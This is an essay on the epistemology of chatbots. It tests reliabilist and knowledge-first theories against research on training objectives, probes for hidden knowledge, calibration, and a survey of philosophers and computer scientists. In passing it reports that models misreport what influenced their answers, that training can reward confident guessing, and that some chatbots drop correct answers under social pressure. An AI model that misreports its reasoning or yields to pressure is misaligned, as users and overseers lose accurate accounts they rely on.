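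Paul's premise that such models lack world models is too strong as a general claim. Yildirim and Paul were more cautious in 2023, citing Othello-GPT as evidence that next-word training can recover the process that produced the data. They expected language models to have partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, but doubted that the Othello result would extend easily to ordinary language. An Othello board has 64 squares, each of which can have its own symbol, but nobody can list the building blocks of everything people write about. Even for colours, which have a simple structure, one study they cite found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a model's representations and human perception.

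So we have to ask subject by subject whether a chatbot knows. A chatbot with a model of Japan's geography should be able to complete a sentence about Koraku-en, tell a traveller to go west from Osaka to get there, warn her that she cannot walk there from Tokyo, and suggest Okayama Castle for the same afternoon. If editing one internal state changed all of these answers together, we would have little reason to call the chatbot's knowledge merely instrumental.

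### What training selects

On Kornblith's account, a belief explains what one plover does, and knowledge explains why plovers can detect predators. The belief that Koraku-en is in Okayama might explain a chatbot's answer on one occasion. Knowledge would explain why the chatbot has the capacity to answer such questions, with training taking the place of natural selection. The argument applies to the chatbot if training kept the capacity because it reliably produces truths.

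*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says such arguments commit the redescription fallacy. But the training objective matters more to knowledge than to belief. For a reliabilist, a belief counts as knowledge only if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, and next-word training tends to produce probable text, which is not necessarily true.

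Suppose 100 documents name the garden's city. Ninety say Okayama, and ten say Tokyo, perhaps because their writers confused it with Koishikawa Korakuen, a different garden. The loss on each document is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the word that came next. The average loss is lowest when the network gives Okayama a probability of 0.9 and Tokyo 0.1. If ninety of the writers had made the mistake, the average loss would be lowest with Tokyo at 0.9.

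Next-word training therefore selects for agreement with what people write. The network gets the garden's location right because people who write about gardens usually know where those gardens are. Kornblith can still say that the capacity is reliable in this environment, since he thinks knowledge depends on how well an ability fits its environment. But he cannot say that training kept the capacity because it yields truths. Training kept it because it produces text that agrees with what people write, which is also why training kept the capacity to continue horoscopes.

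Reinforcement learning on checked answers is different because it does not reward popular mistakes. Developers give the model questions with known answers, reward it when it answers correctly, and adjust the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely. A lucky guess can be rewarded, just as a lucky belief can save a nest, but a capacity that is rewarded across thousands of varied questions must produce right answers regularly. Its reliability then explains why training kept it, which is the explanation Kornblith wants. Training on human ratings falls in between, because raters can reward only what seems true to them.

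Training a chatbot on answers checked for accuracy doesn't necessarily make it reliable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training favours "I don't know", which still scores zero. The first scheme rewards only true answers but can still produce a model that asserts many falsehoods.

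Detecting foxes helps the plover, whereas true answers serve only the chatbot's developers and users. This difference seems less important, because we say that a sheepdog knows where the sheep are even though farmers bred sheepdogs for their own benefit. A bigger limitation is that developers can check sums and computer programs much more easily than most of what people ask about, so the best case for Kornblith's explanation covers only part of what a chatbot can do.

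### Five definitions turned into tests

Other theories of knowledge set different conditions. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five of these theories into conditions for language models and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, what they thought of the definitions.

| Definition of knowledge | Condition for a model | Response |
|---|---|---|
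| True belief | Confident in a true claim and everything that follows from it, with no belief that contradicts it | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confident in a true claim, with a rationale or a source in the training data | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| A basic state that nothing else defines | Has the claim in its "knowledge bank" | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed |
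| Belief arising from intellectual virtue | Believes a true claim for reasons "motivated only by truthfulness" | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | Probably right about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% of philosophers disagreed; 31% of computer scientists agreed |

Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences with a small Llama 3 model and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model generated statements that platypuses are mammals, have fur, and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that the model fails the true-belief test, because its answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It passes the prediction test, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals, and the justification test, because it produced a sound explanation when they asked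 for one.

Failing the model on this test seems too harsh. Most people would say that birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't, because "birds fly" allows for exceptions. The model's answer about mammals can be read the same way. The test also requires a believer to accept everything that follows from a claim, which no person does. The justification test is too easy to pass if a good explanation is enough, because models often misreport what influenced their answers.

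The "knowledge bank" test comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson but represents his view poorly. In its most extreme version, a model knows whatever it outputs, including falsehoods, whereas Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, says that one can know something only if it is true. The philosophers who rejected the definition in the survey may therefore still accept his view.

Of the five definitions, the one based on virtue comes closest to Kornblith's, but he requires only that a process produce truths reliably, regardless of motive. A network trained to predict text could meet his condition without being motivated by truthfulness or anything else.

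In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 11% of the philosophers said that language models already know things, and 54% said they do not. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree because they define knowledge differently. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the virtue definition was popular with both groups, and the computer scientists also reported understanding language models better. Language models have improved a great deal since the survey, so both groups may now answer the first question differently.

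### Knowledge that a model does not express

All these tests begin with what a model says, but a model might also know things it never says. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. They take every pair that consists of a right answer, a, and a plausible wrong one, b, and count how often the right one gets the higher score:

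K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs).

Here q is the question and S is a method of using the model to score answers. K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question.

An external score comes from the probabilities a model gives to its output, such as the probability that it will generate the answer, or that it will output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations, and Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe to compute one. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K, averaged over many questions, than any external score does.

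Researchers asked Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
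| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The first score ranks "Volvo" above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none of them. The probe ranks both above all four, even though the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

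Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

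The results show that models encode information that their answers do not reveal. It is less clear that a K of 1 amounts to knowledge, because knowledge requires belief. In the Volvo example, the probe gave every answer, right or wrong, a probability below one half. Similarly, a detective may think the butler is more likely than any other suspect to be the murderer, but still think he is probably innocent. If the butler did it, she has ranked the suspects correctly without believing that he did it. The probe's output may not match the model's own confidence, so the example doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, but it does show that a correct ranking doesn't require belief.

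Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden knowledge to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, and their knowledge explains why. For a model, the probability of saying "True" tests recognition in a similar way. This score gave a higher K than the other external scores in every setting, so models can often verify answers they are unlikely to generate. But when only the probe finds the right answer, ascribing knowledge to the model explains the probe's success without explaining anything the model does. To connect such a state with behaviour, researchers would need to edit it and see whether the model's answers or decisions changed. They would also need to ask about related facts, such as what kind of vehicle the B58 is, which Gekhman and colleagues left for later work.

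### Whose knowledge the probe finds

A probe might predict a model's success by detecting something about the question that any good observer could notice. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two sets of probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One set used that model's activations for the question, and the other used the activations of different models reading the same question.

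On the full sets of questions, probes trained on other models generally did about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one model would succeed was also a sign that another would. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It had no advantage on the mathematical questions, and on one set of school problems the outside probes did better at most layers.

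Memory plausibly explains the difference, since naming a bus manufacturer depends on what the model has retained, while the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum. Consistent with this, the advantage for factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones. But the researchers did not intervene on the activations, and much of the probes' success came from familiarity. Even when the researchers reduced a factual question to its names and nouns, a probe could still predict fairly well whether the model would answer it correctly.

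These results count against the claim that models have much private insight into whether they will be right, but less strongly against the claim that models know the facts. On Kornblith's account, a plover can know about the fox without knowing that it knows. Williamson also denies that people can always tell whether they know something. Two models that both encode the fact that Koraku-en is in Okayama could each know it, as two people could.

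Ashuach and colleagues also compared different questions, while Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question. The difficulty of a question cannot help to rank its answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, its activations added little to predictions across questions once the predictions took difficulty into account, but still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. To test whether hidden knowledge is specific to a model, researchers could use probes on other models to rank the same answers, and concentrate on facts that only one of the models gets right.

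### Where reliability holds and where it fails

Reliability is how often a model is right, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches that rate. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 will be right. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated, as long as it expresses low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Good calibration would help users pick out the answers that are reliable enough to count as knowledge.

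Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence indicates whether its answers are correct. Ashuach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which models judged quite accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that a model's solutions are wrong more often when they are long or written with low confidence.

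But a model can also be highly confident in a false answer. Gemma gave "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being true, the same as it gave "Volvo Buses". In Lu's experiments, the model that multiplied 14 by 14 and got 197 gave its answer an 86% probability of being correct. For each combination of model and subject, Lu collected between 249 and 2,146 answers that the model confidently misjudged. He selected questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so these numbers do not show how common such misjudgements are.

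The difference between well-known and obscure facts is large. The models that Gekhman and colleagues tested got only about 21% of the questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors right with their ordinary answers. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 24%. When the researchers added the right answer to samples that lacked it, accuracy reached 32%, so most of the chosen answers were still wrong.

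A reliabilist therefore has to decide which questions to count. A chatbot may be very reliable about famous gardens, less reliable about Japanese geography, and unreliable about obscure facts in general. The question about Koraku-en belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. Kornblith can appeal to the environment in which an animal's abilities evolved, but people ask chatbots about almost anything. Under Paul's condition of reliability in a given use, the user's purpose determines which questions count. This is sensible advice about when to trust an answer, but it means that a chatbot could gain or lose knowledge, with no change in its internal state, when a different person asks the question.

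It seems better to group questions by the process the model uses to answer them. Fierro and colleagues cite research that tries to tell from a model's internal mechanisms whether it is recalling a fact or guessing. If the model recalls the answer "Okayama", and nearly everything it recalls is correct, the answer is a good candidate for knowledge even if the same model guesses badly about record labels. The user may still be unable to tell recalled answers from guesses, because a guess can sound just as sure.

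### What "knows" adds to "truly believes"

Suppose a chatbot learned where a small museum was, and the museum later moved to another city. Earlier tourists found the museum because the chatbot's answer was true. The chatbot still gives the same answer, but a tourist who follows it now goes to the wrong city. Williamson describes a similar case, in which a citizen who has not heard of Lincoln's assassination still believes that Lincoln is President. He no longer knows it, though nothing has changed from his point of view.

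True belief is enough to explain why the earlier tourists arrived. To show that knowledge explains more, we need a case in which two believers are both right but only one of them knows. Kornblith thinks this difference doesn't affect what either will do. Williamson disagrees. He holds that knowing is itself a mental state, whereas truly believing that it is raining combines a mental state, the belief, with a fact about the weather.

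His best-known example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. We can explain this by saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house. Saying that he had a true belief that there was one is a worse explanation, because someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed when the only diamond was in a drawer in the study. His belief that the house contained a diamond would still have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

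Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, set out the condition that such cases need to meet:

Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | T).

A is the action, K is knowing the relevant fact, and T is believing it truly without knowing it. Williamson needs A to be much more probable given K than given T. In another of his examples, a man knocks at your door and you keep quiet. If he knows that you are in, he will probably take offence. If he only has a true belief, he may have reached it by a bad inference, and your silence may lead him to give it up.

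Magnus and Cohen reply that the explanation depends on how well the man's belief holds up. A man who knows and a man whose true belief will survive scrutiny are equally likely to take offence, so mentioning knowledge adds nothing. Williamson might object that this second category is artificial, invented to match what knowledge already explains. In a related case, Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, says he took the need to add truth by hand to rational belief as a sign of a research programme in decline. Magnus and Cohen answer the charge of artificiality by pointing out that whatever will make the man's belief last is already present when he knocks, so an explanation can cite it directly.

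Their reply is especially strong for neural networks. Two chatbots might both say that Koraku-en is in Okayama, one because it learned this from many accurate descriptions of the garden, and the other because it learned a false rule that every garden whose name ends in "-en" is in Okayama. If a user points out that Kenroku-en is in Kanazawa, the second chatbot may abandon its answer about Koraku-en, while the first has no reason to. Someone who says that only the first chatbot knows where Koraku-en is can correctly predict this difference. But if researchers can find the false rule inside the second chatbot, they can predict the same difference without mentioning knowledge, and can also predict that the chatbot will put Kairaku-en, which is in Mito, in the wrong city.

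Most users cannot look inside a chatbot, and for them "it knows" might still be a useful summary of how well an answer will hold up. It works for people because those who know something usually have grounds that hold up under new questions. Knowing and holding up are less closely linked in chatbots, since some abandoned the correct answer about Spain's capital under social pressure and others defended planted falsehoods. How long a model keeps to an answer therefore depends heavily on how developers trained it to respond to disagreement, as well as on its grounds for the answer.
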